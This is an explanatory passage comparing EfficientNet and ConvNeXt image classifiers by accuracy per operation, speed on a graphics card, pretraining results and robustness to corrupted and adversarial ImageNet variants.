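EfficientNets still compare well on accuracy for a given number of operations. B4 has 82.9% accuracy with 4.2 billion operations, and ConvNeXt-T has 82.1% with 4.5 billion. The smallest EfficientNet, B0, uses 0.39 billion, far below the range Liu and colleagues tested.

Large EfficientNets are less attractive when speed matters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, EfficientNet-B7 and ConvNeXt-L both had 84.3% accuracy, but on the same graphics card B7 classified 55 images per second and ConvNeXt-L classified 147. EfficientNetV2-L was more accurate and faster than B7, with 85.7% accuracy at 84 images per second. It was also more accurate than any ConvNeXt when the models were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. After pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, the largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8% and the largest EfficientNetV2 reached 87.3%.

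ConvNeXt-B had an mCE of 46.8 on corrupted images, well below the 59.4 that Cihang Xie and colleagues measured for an ordinary B7 with similar standard accuracy. But the small test images probably made B7 look worse, and the training recipes differed. ConvNeXt-B had no such advantage on ImageNet-A, where it scored 36.7% and B7 scored 37.7%. CNS-Bench includes no EfficientNets, so their performance on its gradual shifts is unknown.
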